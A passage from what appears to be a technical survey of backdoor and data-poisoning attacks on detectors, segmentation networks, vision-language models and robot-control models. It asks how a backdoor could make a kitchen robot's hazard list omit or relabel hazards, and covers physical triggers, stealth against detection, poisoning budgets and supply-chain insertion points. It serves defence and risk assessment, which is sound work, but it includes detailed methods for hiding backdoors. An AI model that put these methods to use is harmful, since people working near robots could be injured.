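Here z is the detector's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score 4 points above the threshold adds about 4.0 to the loss, and a score 4 points below it adds about 0.02. Training therefore lowers the true class's score whenever the trigger is present. If the attacker supplies no replacement label, the detector treats the object as background, so omitting an object amounts to relabelling it as background.

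The table compares this method with deleting the boxes from the annotations. Clean accuracy is mean average precision on COCO, a score out of 100 that reflects missed objects and wrong or badly placed boxes.

| Detector | Clean accuracy, unaltered | Clean accuracy with BadDet+ | Objects hidden by BadDet+ | Objects hidden by deleting boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 38.0 | 97.0% | 35.1% |
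| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 36.1 | 98.5% | 39.7% |
| DINO | 50.4 | 44.4 | 97.6% | 97.4% |

An integrator who knew DINO's published score would probably notice a loss of six points, but the losses on the other two detectors are small enough to look like normal variation between training runs. The attack requires control over the training process, which a supplier of finished models has but someone who only contributes photographs lacks. It was less reliable in physical tests, where it hid 60% to 85% of real traffic signs with the trigger at fixed positions.

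In all of these disappearance tests, the trigger was on the object that disappeared. The tests are good evidence that a sticker on a pan could hide the pan from the model, but weaker evidence that a mug elsewhere on the counter could hide it.

### Regions that change class

Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, using its surroundings as context. For example, a grey patch between two kerbs is more likely to be road than wall. A trigger in one part of the image can therefore change the label of another part.

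Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, showed this with a trigger already in the pictures. In training images that contained both a wall and a person, they relabelled the person's pixels as "palm" and left the photographs unchanged. Three networks trained on these images then labelled 72% to 76% of people's pixels as palm when a wall was in view. The networks' accuracy on clean images, measured as the average overlap between predicted and correct regions, fell by at most 0.6 points. Walls are too common to be a useful trigger indoors, but an attacker could train a network the same way with something rarer.

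*Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published match to a spill relabelled as floor. It describes an attack that makes a network label cars as road. The trigger was a Hello Kitty picture that covered about 0.6% of the image and never touched a car. A DeepLabV3 network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with 20% of the training images altered, labelled 93% of car pixels as road when the trigger was present, compared with 0.13% for an unaltered network. The overlap score on clean images fell only from 73.6 to 73.2, and the network labelled the rest of each triggered scene about as well as before.

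The attack initially worked better when the trigger was close to the car. With 5% of the images altered and the trigger placed next to cars during training, the success rate was 82% for nearby triggers and 46% for triggers 120 to 150 pixels away. Lan and colleagues then also gave 50,000 random pixels in each altered image the label of another class from the same image. The network cannot predict those labels from neighbouring pixels, so it learns to use more of the scene. With this change, the success rate stayed above 90% at every distance tested.

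A printed trigger outdoors made the model label 60% to 64% of car pixels as road. If errors were spread evenly over a spill on CORE's floor plan, a 60% error rate would open most of the spill's squares to the robot, while a 40% rate would open few.

In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) found that relabelling is easier when the true class and the false one normally appear together, as riders and roads do. Spills and floors are another such pair. The group pasted a motorbike into 10% of the training images and relabelled the riders in them as road. They also gave a few of each rider's pixels the labels of other things usually found near roads, such as pavements and cars. On Cityscapes, the backdoored networks labelled between 94.5% and 99.8% of rider pixels as road when the motorbike was present, depending on the network. Other motorbikes worked almost as well, even ones from a different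 photo collection. The group compared accuracy on clean images mainly with that of other backdoored networks, so it is unclear how much the attack lowers that accuracy relative to an unaltered network.

These networks choose from a fixed list of classes. CORE uses SAM 3, which marks the pixels that match a phrase, so an attacker would have to train it to mark too few pixels for "spill" or too many for "floor". The principle is the same, but the success rates may not apply to SAM 3.

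### Added and substituted words

Most of the robot systems take only text from the vision-language model, so experiments on text are the most relevant to the hazard list. An early example, *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), trained BLIP-2, which captions images and answers questions about them, to insert a fixed word, sentence or web address whenever a patch of 20 by 20 pixels appeared in the image. The inserted text appeared in 97.5% to 99.7% of outputs across five datasets. On the larger question-answering dataset, the model's score on images without the patch was 66.1 before the attack and between 65.5 and 66.7 afterwards.

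Ordinary training on the altered captions tended to damage the rest of the sentence, producing phrases such as "eating a spoon". Lyu and colleagues prevented this with an extra loss term that keeps each predicted word close in meaning to the correct one. An attacker altering a hazard list would need to avoid similar damage, since a garbled entry could break the required format and draw attention.

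TrojVLM adds text and never removes any. An extra entry shrinks the safe set in a system that lists only hazards, but in CORE it could label a region as safe. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes VLOOD, a later attack from the same line of research, as an attack for people who have no access to the model's original training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and plans to upload an altered copy is in that position.

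Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, came closer to a relabelled hazard by changing a single word. If y is the normal output, s a chosen word and t its replacement, the triggered output is

y* = y with s replaced by t, if y contains s
y* = y, otherwise

When a small logo appeared in the corner of an image, a backdoored LLaVA wrote the wrong word, such as "cat" instead of "dog" or "ship" instead of "car", in 97.4% of captions. That rate is an average over five word pairs, with 100 test images each. Caption scores on clean images fell only slightly. In a separate test, a backdoored LLaVA described a red traffic light as green in all 50 test images with a speed-limit sign, and never did so without the sign.

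In a hazard list, this payload could replace "unsafe" with "safe", or "pan" with "plate". In the second case, the software would search the image for a plate and place no constraint on the pan, although the list would be as long as before. Entries in a hazard list are more like short answers to questions than like captions, and the same attack worked on only 65% of short answers (37% to 90%, depending on the words). Its success rate on hazard lists might therefore be lower than on captions.

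### Boxes around the wrong object

Some vision-language models also return the coordinates of an object that the user describes, a task known as visual grounding. In *IAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models to return the location of an object the attacker chose, whatever the user had asked for. For example, a user who asks for the birthday cake might get a box around the wine instead.

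On RefCOCO, a set of photographs with descriptions of single objects, the attack succeeded on 59% of images with LLaVA, 67% with InternVL-2.5 and 49% with Ferret. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The group attributes the moderate success rates to the many objects that had never been targets in training. An attack that always hides the same object, such as a stove, would be a simpler task.

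If a misplaced box moves the exclusion zone from the pan to a vase, the safe set gains the area around the pan and loses the area around the vase, so the new set neither contains the old one nor lies inside it. If the vase was already on the list, the effect is the same as omitting the pan.

The trigger in this experiment is poorly suited to attacking a robot. It is a faint pattern over the whole image, which a second network computes separately for each picture and target. An attacker would have to alter the robot's camera feed to add it, and with that access could erase the pan from the image instead. Li and colleagues therefore provide evidence that a backdoor can redirect boxes, but not that an object in the room could activate it.

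### The missing robot experiment

Apparently no one has published a test of a backdoor that drops hazards or relabels regions as safe in a model that writes constraints for a robot's safety filter. *AttackVLA* (2025) covers backdoors on simulated and real robots, but in vision-language-action models, which don't produce a list of hazards. The case against constraint extraction rests on the mathematics of the filter and on inference from detectors, segmentation networks and captioning models.

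Most of that inference is sound. The training objective for an omission is the same as for any other payload, except that the target output is a shorter list. Nothing in the captioning results suggests that omitting a line is harder to learn than changing a word. The effect of removing a constraint is mathematically certain.

The inference from single images to a moving robot is weaker, because the robot sees the same pan many times. Suppose the robot keeps every hazard the model reports even once. If the backdoor works on 97% of frames, independently, the robot has a 26% chance of catching the pan within ten frames. If it works on 60%, the chance is over 99%. Consecutive frames look alike, so the backdoor's failures would cluster and the true chances would be lower. Even so, a success rate that is alarming for single images may be too low to hide a hazard from a robot that keeps earlier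 detections.

### Which payload is harder to notice

Omitting a hazard leaves a valid list that is one entry shorter. Every remaining entry is true, and an integrator who reads the log doesn't know how many entries to expect, since kitchens contain different numbers of hazards and models without a backdoor miss some too. The filter's record doesn't reveal the omission either, because it looks the same whether the hazard was dropped from the list or was never in the room.

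A false label applies to a particular place, so another sensor's readings there may contradict it. If the map shows road where a car is parked, a depth camera will detect a solid object more than a metre high. If the model labels a hot pan as a cool plate, a thermal camera can measure its temperature. The same cameras could also detect a pan that the model omitted, but only if the software searches the whole scene for hot or solid objects that have no constraint.

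When the trigger appears late, comparing the model's output with its output for earlier frames can expose both payloads. Suppose the robot has almost stopped at 0.7 m when someone puts the mug on the counter. The next hazard list omits the pan, so the robot speeds up, and at 0.5 m/s it touches the pan 0.6 seconds later. Software that compared the two lists would find that the pan had been dropped while it was still in view. Because people do move pans, the software also needs a way to recognise that the pan is still there. The comparison fails if the mug was there from the start.

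A backdoor that drops a hazard from the map is harder to notice in most scenes than one that relabels it as safe, but a thin spill relabelled as floor may be harder still. The spill has almost no height and may be at room temperature, so depth and thermal sensors may miss it. The safety filter still brakes for the part of the spill that remains on the map, so it appears to be working normally. An integrator can make omissions easier to catch by requiring the model to label every object and stretch of floor that the other sensors find. A backdoored model would then have to leave a visible gap or give a false label that software can check.

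## Experiments with everyday objects as triggers

Most of the attacks on detectors, segmentation networks and captioning models used a patch digitally pasted into the image. Someone who wanted to hide a stove from a kitchen robot would normally have to put a physical object in the room. A camera never records an object exactly the same way twice, so a backdoor that responds reliably to a pasted patch may not respond to a physical object such as a mug.

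### How an object differs from a patch

A patch has the same pixels in every image, often in the same corner. The appearance of an object depends above all on distance. An object W metres wide and d metres away covers a width of about

w = fW/d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 600, a mug 8 cm wide covers 96 pixels at half a metre but only 16 at three metres, and its area in the image shrinks by a factor of 36. Turning the mug can hide its logo or its handle. A warm lamp makes a white mug look yellow, and a kettle in front of it may cover half of it.

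The earlier definition of a backdoor used T(x) for the image x with the trigger added. When the trigger is a physical object, its appearance also depends on the view, so T(x) becomes T_v(x), where v stands for the distance, the angle, the lighting and anything blocking the object. The attack success rate is then an average over views as well as scenes, so it depends on which views the researchers included. A backdoor that always works at half a metre and never at three metres would have a 50% success rate in a test split evenly between the two distances, but close to 100% on a robot arm whose camera hangs half a metre above the counter.

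### One mug or any mug

An attacker can choose a particular object as the trigger, such as a white mug with a certain logo, or a whole category, such as all mugs. A category is easy to use because the attacker can pick up a mug anywhere, but other people can also activate the backdoor by accident when they handle mugs. A particular mug rarely turns up by accident, but the model has to distinguish it from similar mugs, and the attacker has to bring that mug or a copy.

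The false-activation rate is the share of trigger-free scenes in which the payload appears. Random scenes give a misleadingly low rate if few of them contain anything like the trigger, so a separate test with lookalikes is more informative. For the white mug, the lookalikes might be other white mugs and a bowl with the same logo.

CORE's vision-language model takes 4.1 seconds per image, so it processes about 7,000 images in an eight-hour shift. Even a false-activation rate of 0.3% would therefore produce about 21 false activations per shift. If a car braked for no reason that often, its owner would soon notice and have it repaired. Missed hazards would be harder to notice. If each image contained one hazard and the model normally missed 7.5% of them, as GPT-4o did in Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' comparison, the 21 extra omissions would be hidden among more than 500 ordinary ones.

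### From face recognition to driving

Early research on physical triggers concerned face recognition. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) presents a large collection of photographs that contain real trigger objects, with no digital editing, and uses them to poison the training data of three standard face-recognition networks. Common objects worked as triggers, although the networks' sensitivities limited which objects could be used. The leading defences of the time consistently failed because they relied on assumptions that did not hold for physical triggers. Face recognition is a fairly easy test for such triggers, since a face usually fills much of the picture.

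*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes BadVLMDriver, an attack on cars in which a vision-language model advises a conventional driving system. The attacker supplies the model and controls its training. The triggers are a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant, and the payload is advice to brake or accelerate suddenly. In the most dangerous case, the model describes sudden acceleration as the safe action when a pedestrian is holding a red balloon. This resembles a hazard list that labels a dangerous region as safe.

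The group used an image-editing model to add the trigger objects to 3,000 street photographs for training. On 1,000 other photographs edited in the same way, the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 gave the dangerous advice 58% to 90% of the time, depending on the object and the payload, and MiniGPT-4 did so 57% to 79% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 also recommended sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 real photographs of people with balloons. Training on edited images was enough to make the backdoor respond to real balloons, so an attacker doesn't need real photographs of the trigger to train one.

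The backdoor was more likely to fail in complicated scenes, such as one with many bicycles, and a kitchen counter can be just as cluttered. The test used only still images and no moving car, and a real driving system might have rejected the model's advice.

On unedited street photographs, LLaVA-1.5 gave the dangerous advice 0.3% to 3.7% of the time. The rate was highest for the traffic cone, perhaps because some ordinary street scenes contain real cones. Ni and colleagues did not test lookalikes such as a red umbrella. They found that careless training produces a backdoor that often activates without its trigger, which an integrator would notice within minutes. When every triggered training example used the same stock sentence, the false-activation rate rose to between 35% and 83%. When they left out the matching clean examples, it exceeded 96%.

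Light may also serve as a trigger. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on driving models that uses reflections instead of objects.

### An altered list inside a robot arm's software

In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) attacked a robot arm system in which one model passes a list of object names to another, much as in constraint-extraction systems. Suppose a user tells the arm to put the rubbish in the bin. GPT-4-turbo, a hosted language model, breaks the task into steps and lists the objects involved as [rubbish, bin]. A second model finds each named object in the camera image, and the control software moves the gripper to those positions.

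The attacker inserts another vision-language model between the planner and the model that finds the objects. This added model receives the planner's list and the camera image, and passes the list on unchanged unless the trigger is in view. If it is, the added model changes the list, and the rest of the system acts on the new version. The model that finds objects still locates the bin correctly, and the arm still goes where the software sends it. Similarly, a safety filter that works perfectly will still miss any hazard left off its list.

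The group tested three ways of changing the list, each with its own trigger. It gave a real robot arm 18 everyday instructions in each of three runs, and repeated the test with four models for finding objects. Without the attack, the arm completed 59% of its tasks on average.

| Change to the list | Trigger | New list for "put rubbish in bin" | Attack success, real arm | Attack success, simulation | Tasks completed without the trigger, real arm |
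|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the order | Blue block | [bin, rubbish] | 35% | 86% | 50% |
| Repeat the first object | Textured pen | [rubbish, rubbish] | 56% | 86% | 59% |
| Replace the last object | Yellow CD | [rubbish, person] | 44% | 90% | 59% |

The attack figures for the real arm are lower than those from simulation, but the two tests used different robot systems, and the arm often failed even without an attack. With Alibaba's hosted model Qwen-vl-max finding the objects, the arm completed 89% of its tasks without the attack, and the attack that replaces the last object succeeded 83% of the time. With the open-weight model MiniGPT-v2, those figures were 31% and 0%. This attack succeeds only if the arm can carry out the wrong task. Deleting a name from a hazard list doesn't depend on the arm's ability, so the 83% is probably a better guide to how often a deletion attack would succeed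 than the 44% average.

These results came from GPT-4o with a hidden written instruction that described the trigger and the change to make. GPT-4o's weights were unaltered, so the backdoor was in the software around the model. An earlier version of the attack altered the weights of moondream2, a small open-weight model, by fine-tuning it on 270 examples with a yellow CD as the trigger. That version succeeded only 17% of the time on the real arm.

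A separate test of the fine-tuned model shows that the camera's view affects how often the backdoor works. When the CD was in the picture, the model made the intended change to the list for 38% of images from the phone that had taken the training photographs, and for 22% and 32% of images from the cameras mounted on two robot arms. On images without the CD, the model returned the right list at least 95% of the time with every camera. The backdoor was stealthy but unreliable, which may be due more to the small model and small training set than to a general weakness of physical triggers.

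The attack also requires unusual access, because the attacker must add a component to the robot's software, though they don't need the robot's training data or the weights of its original models. Wang and colleagues assume that the robot's owner has outsourced the system to an untrustworthy provider. An integrator who assembles the software and downloads only the models would be harder to attack this way. Anyone who traced the list from one program to the next could also find the added component.

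### Simulated homes and robot arms

The other main studies took place in simulation, where researchers can repeat a scene with and without the trigger. Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, altered vision-language models that choose each action of a household robot. In one set of homes, the trigger was a kitchen knife, and the payload was to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In the other set, the trigger was a vase, which the robot would pick up and drop on the floor.

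The attacker in that study fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as an ordinary improved version. The researchers also put a backdoor in GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the attack was possible even though the weights stayed on the owner's servers. The GPT-4o backdoor worked in 32% of triggered scenarios with the knife and 56% with the vase. The backdoors in two open-weight models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, worked in 59% to 81%. Those models had an extra stage of training on pairs of images that differed only in whether the trigger was present.

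The extra stage had an even larger effect on stealth. Without it, InternVL3-8B began to reason about the trigger in 81% of trigger-free scenarios in one set of homes, while neither open-weight model did so in any trigger-free scenario when the stage was included. The backdoored models also completed slightly more of their normal tasks than models fine-tuned without a backdoor, but even the best model completed only 34% of its tasks.

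In training, knives appeared only where they normally lie, such as on kitchen and living-room tables. Over 27 tasks with knives in bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways, the knife still activated the backdoor 92.3% of the time. Most failures with the vase were cases where the backdoor did not activate, partly because a small or half-hidden vase is hard to see.

*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack on vision-language-action models, which control the robot arm directly. The attack mainly targeted the open-weight model OpenVLA, used a red mug and a red stick as physical triggers, and aimed only to make the robot fail at its task. The attacker controls training, which has two stages. The first stage changes the part of the model that processes images until an image containing the trigger produces internal features unlike those of any normal image. The second stage trains the rest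 of the model only on clean data, so it is never trained to handle these unusual features, and the arm drifts off course when the trigger appears.

*BadVLA* doesn't use the ordinary attack success rate. Its figure compares the altered model with an unaltered one:

ASR = (1 − S_t/B_t) × (S_c/B_c), with a maximum of 100%

S is the share of tasks that the altered model completes, and B is the share that the unaltered model completes, with the trigger (t) or on clean scenes (c). In one group of tasks with a mug as the trigger, the altered model completed 5% of tasks with the mug present and 100% without it, while the unaltered model completed 95% and 98.3%. The formula gives 96.4%. The mug alone hardly disturbed the arm, since the unaltered model did almost as well with it as without it.

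*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with less access and a more specific aim. The attack, GoBA, only adds examples to the training data. In one demonstration in ten, the arm ignored its instruction, picked up a box with a toxic-material label and put it on the right-hand side of the table. After training, the model π0 did the same in 97.0% of simulated runs with the box present, and OpenVLA did so in 58.4%.

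*BadVLA* also reports two simpler poisoning attacks, both of which ruined the model's performance even on clean scenes. One of them paired the trigger with random movements. GoBA paired its trigger with a sensible sequence of actions, and the model still performed well on clean scenes. This suggests that a model can learn a coherent payload, such as a hazard list with one line missing, more easily than a chaotic one, though a comparison between two studies isn't a controlled experiment.

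The table compares the five studies. For clean performance, it lists the altered system's result on scenes without the trigger, followed by the result of an unaltered or honestly trained system.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Test | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Model training | 100 real photographs with a balloon | 92% | 79.6 vs 79.8 (question-answering score) |
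| Wang and colleagues | An added software component | Real arm, 18 instructions, three runs | 17–56% | 50–59% vs 59% of tasks |
| Zhan and colleagues, open-weight models | Model weights | 100 clean and 100 triggered scenarios in each set of simulated homes | 59–81% | 18–34% vs 17–32% of tasks |
| *BadVLA*, mug | Model training | Simulated arm, number of runs not stated | 96–100% by its own formula | 95–100% vs 97–98% of tasks |
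| Zhou and colleagues | 10% of the training demonstrations | Simulated arm, three rounds of tests | 97.0% (π0), 58.4% (OpenVLA) | 94.9% vs 94.2% (π0), 79.6% vs 76.5% (OpenVLA) |

Later studies have mostly varied what the backdoor makes the robot do and how the attacker implants it. *AttackVLA* mentions TabVLA, an attack that makes an arm release its gripper whenever the trigger appears. *TMT* (2026) illustrates a similar attack, DropVLA, in which the arm approaches the right object and then opens its gripper at the wrong moment. *FlipVLA* (2026) requires no training. The attacker flips selected bits in the stored parameters of a finished model so that the robot fails at its task when a chosen object is visible.

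Some newer backdoors use triggers other than objects. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) covers triggers made of words, pixels, physical objects and the robot's own state. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot's state, and *TrapVLA* (2026) hides its triggers in text. Neither approach fits constraint extraction well, because a model that receives only a camera image and a fixed instruction has no information about the arm's position, and the integrator writes the instruction. For such a model, an object in the room remains the most practical trigger.

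### When a similar object sets off the backdoor

Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of lookalikes, using a packet of cookies as the trigger and OpenVLA as the model. After training with the original packaging, the arm completed the payload in 62.3% of runs with that packet and 56.5% of runs with a packet covered in random coloured noise, which a person would never confuse with the original. The effect did not transfer to plain black or plain white packets.

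The packet's size also mattered, but only when it changed after training. A packet shrunk to a tenth of its normal length worked about as well as a full-sized one if the model had trained on the small packet. But a model trained on one size generally did not respond to others. The one exception was a model trained on a packet 1.5 times the normal length, which also responded to the normal packet.

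In these experiments, the model had learned to respond to some combination of size and surface pattern that a person would not think of as a kind of object, rather than to one particular packet or to packets of cookies in general. An integrator who suspected the packet and tested a smaller one might wrongly conclude that the model was clean. An unrelated object with a busy pattern might also trigger the backdoor by accident.

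A large general-purpose model makes mistakes that are easier to understand. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for the blue block. This may explain why the arm completed only 50% of its normal tasks with that trigger, compared with 59% with the other two. The group described its triggers narrowly, as a "yellow CD" instead of a "CD", so that fewer objects would match.

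The newest work, *FlipVLA*, accounts for objects that resemble the trigger. The attacker uses scenes with distractor objects to help choose which bits to flip, and aims to preserve normal performance in those scenes as well as in clean ones. If this approach succeeds widely, people will discover backdoors by accident less often.

### From wrong actions to missing hazards

Most of these payloads change an action or a plan. A backdoor in a constraint-extraction model would have to remove one item from a structured list and might have to keep removing it while the robot moves.

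Making a model omit a hazard is in one respect much easier than making a robot perform an action, because an omission needs no physical skill. OpenVLA completed GoBA's payload in 58.4% of runs, but it at least touched the toxic box in about 96%, which shows that the backdoor had activated. When the trigger was a knife, which is hard to grasp, the arm completed the payload in only 25.6% of runs and tried but failed in another 59.0%. Zhan and colleagues also describe attacks that activated but failed because the simulated robot couldn't navigate or grip properly. A missing line in a hazard list takes effect as soon as the software reads the list, so activation rates are a fairer comparison than completion rates.

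The fixed instruction also helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar text hurt their fine-tuned model more than unfamiliar images did. A constraint-extraction model receives the same request with every image, so the attacker only has to prepare for new scenes. The payload is harder to notice as well. A person watching an arm put the bin in the rubbish knows something is wrong, but a robot whose constraints omit a hazard carries on with its assigned task until it gets too close to that hazard.

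The attack is harder because the backdoor has to remove only the pan from the hazard list and leave the knife block, the spill and the brackets in place. The method in *BadVLA* passes uninterpretable features to the rest of the model. Applied to a hazard list, it might produce nonsense that breaks the required format, and the software would reject the answer. Wang and colleagues' attack that replaces the last object comes closest, since it changes one entry and keeps the others. GPT-4o made that change correctly in every triggered image of a separate test, but it was following a written instruction. The fine-tuned moondream2, which had to learn its change to the list from examples, succeeded at most 38% of the time. Yuan and colleagues' attack, which swaps one word in a caption, is better evidence that fine-tuning can produce such a precise change, although its trigger was a digital logo.

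Keeping the pan off the list is harder still. A constraint-extraction model that treats each image separately has no record of its earlier outputs, so the trigger has to be visible in every image in which the model is supposed to omit the pan. Studies of robots that act over many steps may give the wrong impression here. In Zhan and colleagues' design, the robot switches to the attacker's plan for the rest of the task after seeing the knife once, and the model receives a record of its earlier actions, which helps it continue.

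The robot's own movement can take the trigger out of view. Suppose the robot from the earlier example drives straight towards the hot pan, using a camera with a 70-degree horizontal field of view, and the trigger mug stands half a metre to one side of the pan. The mug leaves the picture when the robot is 0.5/tan 35° ≈ 0.71 m from the pan, at x = 0.29 m. The camera then sees the pan without the mug, and the model should list the pan again.

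That helps only if the model answers quickly enough. If it takes half a second, the robot is at x = 0.54 m when the constraint arrives, and the filter can still slow it to 0.16 m/s before the boundary at 0.7 m. If the model takes 4.1 seconds, as CORE's does, the robot reaches the pan after 1.4 seconds, before the corrected list arrives.

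## How a backdoored model could reach a robot integrator

Many people handle a vision-language model before it reaches a robot. Suppose a developer builds an open-weight model around another company's vision encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into numbers for the language part to use, and trains it on captioned pictures from the web. A small company building a robot for restaurant kitchens then downloads the model, adds an adapter that a stranger trained to write hazard lists, fine-tunes the result on photographs of its customers' kitchens, and compresses it to 4 bits per parameter so that it fits on the robot's computer. Someone could plant a backdoor at any of these steps.

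| Step | Who could tamper with it | Access required | What the integrator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web training data | Anyone who publishes captioned pictures | A website that data collectors copy | Usually nothing |
| Vision encoder | Its developer, or someone who republishes it | The encoder's weights and some images | The weights, and often the original release |
| Base weights | The developer's staff, or an intruder | The training process or the finished weights | The weights and published test scores |
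| Fine-tuning data | A data supplier or contractor | Part of the dataset | Every example, if the integrator does the fine-tuning |
| Adapter | Whoever trains and uploads it | A copy of the base model and modest computing power | A small file, often without its training data |
| Compressed copy | Whoever compresses the model, or whoever supplied the original | The full-precision weights | Both versions, if the original is public |
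| Model repository | Someone who takes over an account or an abandoned name | A password or a free account name | The name, the upload history and the files |
| Hosted service | The provider's staff, or an intruder | The provider's systems | Only the answers and a version name |

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) treats most of these steps as a single attack surface and distinguishes where an attacker plants a backdoor from what later triggers it. The mug in the camera's view can trigger a backdoor in a file that the integrator may have installed months earlier. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) adds another route, the toolkits that connect models to ROS, a widely used software framework for robots.

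### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

An attacker who can only publish pictures on the web has the least access. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tested what such an attacker could do to CLIP. CLIP is an OpenAI design that trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. Many vision-language models use the image network as their vision encoder. CLIP's training pictures come from the web without human review, and the automatic cleaning removes duplicates and obvious errors but is not designed to detect pictures planted by attackers.

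Carlini and Terzis pasted a small chequered patch into 300 of the 3 million captioned pictures in a training set and gave those pictures captions that named a class the researchers had chosen. The trained model then assigned new pictures with the patch to that class about half the time, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall measurably. The captions had to vary because training could match a single repeated caption to the pictures by changing only how the text network encodes it, which would leave the image network without the backdoor.

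An attack meant to make the model misread one particular picture succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned examples out of 3 million. A robot's camera never takes the same picture twice, though, so the figure of 300 poisoned examples is more relevant.

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Poisoning a collection of that size would take 40,000 pictures if the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, 0.01%, but still only 300 if the attacker needs a fixed number. For language models, the evidence favours a fixed number. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish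 after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. These models process only text, so the results don't establish that 300 pictures would be enough to poison a modern vision encoder. Making a model produce gibberish is also a cruder attack than making it omit one line from a list.

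Some evidence suggests that poisoned web pictures have little effect on vision-language models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) applied two such attacks to CLIP encoders and measured how similar the encoders' outputs for triggered pictures were to their output for a target image. In the most successful case, the average similarity rose only from 0.232 to 0.265. A classifier built on CLIP compares lists of about 512 numbers, which an attacker can influence through captions. A vision-language model receives a much more detailed description of the image, sometimes over 40,000 numbers long, and captions give an attacker little control over those details.

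Making every triggered picture look like one particular image is demanding, and hiding a pan may require less. But someone who poisons web data cannot choose which developer collects it or check whether the attack worked. This route requires the least access of any in the table and is probably the least dependable.

### Altered vision encoders

An attacker who has the encoder's weights can change its output directly. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes two possible attackers: a provider who trains an encoder and shares it, and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. The attacker fine-tunes the encoder so that any picture with the trigger produces nearly the same output as a reference picture of the attacker's chosen class, such as a photo of a stop sign found online, while pictures without the trigger produce the same output as before.

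A classifier built on a backdoored encoder inherits the backdoor, even if the classifier's own training data are clean. In one test, a traffic-sign classifier built on such an encoder assigned 99% of images containing the trigger to the class the attacker had chosen. In most tests, accuracy on clean images fell by no more than one percentage point. The attack also worked on public encoders from Google and OpenAI.

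Liu and Zhang extended this idea to vision-language models with an attack called BadVision. Developers of models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT use a public encoder and keep it frozen, which means that they leave its weights unchanged while training the rest. A backdoor in the encoder therefore passes into the finished model intact. The attacker trains the altered encoder f′ to maximise the average of

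cos(f′(x + Δ), f(x_target))

over many images x. Here f is the original encoder, Δ is the trigger, x_target is an image that the attacker has chosen, and the cosine is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. The model described the attacker's image fluently and answered follow-up questions about it, whatever was really in front of the camera. A robot with this backdoor might report the hazards of an empty corridor while facing a stove.

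The experiment is strong evidence that altering the encoder is enough to mislead the whole model. But the trigger was faint noise over the whole image, so the experiment doesn't show that a physical object such as a mug could serve as the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) provides further evidence about the encoder, using an ordinary image trigger. When only the vision encoder was trained on poisoned examples, some payloads, such as inserting the attacker's text, still appeared almost every time.

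An integrator can check the encoder more easily than most other parts of the model. If the documentation says the encoder is an unmodified public one, the integrator can download the original and compare the weights. Any difference contradicts the documentation, while a match rules out tampering with the encoder by anyone except the original supplier. The comparison is less useful when the developer has openly fine-tuned the encoder, because fine-tuning also changes the weights.

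### Adapters from strangers

Public model repositories host hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). People often merge one into a base model after little more than a quick check that it works. An attacker can make a backdoored adapter without a large computer or access to anyone else's training process.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, carried out this attack on a small robot car whose language model turned typed instructions into JSON commands for the wheels. In their scenario, an integrator unknowingly loads a compromised adapter. Xie and Wei-Kocsis trained the adapter on about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, with the phrase "robot car" as the trigger. The model returned the correct command when told to move the car forward, but returned a command to turn when told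 to move the "robot car" forward. Across four language models, the attack succeeded 83% of the time on average, and the models handled over 93% of ordinary instructions correctly.

A second version of the adapter taught the model to write "Turn left" in plain words, before the conversion to JSON. That backdoor did not reliably affect the robot's movement, and only the one trained on the exact command format did.

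Each robot's software expects hazard lists in its own format, so someone who alters a general-purpose model to leave a pan off the list has to guess the format or train on several. Someone who offers a kitchen company a ready-made adapter for hazard lists doesn't have this problem, because the adapter's author chooses the format. An integrator therefore has more reason to worry about a specialised adapter from an unknown source than about a general model from the same source.

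### Backdoors that wait for a later step

An integrator who tests a model as soon as it arrives would miss some backdoors, even if the test images happened to include the trigger. These backdoors do nothing until someone compresses or fine-tunes the model, or changes how it runs.

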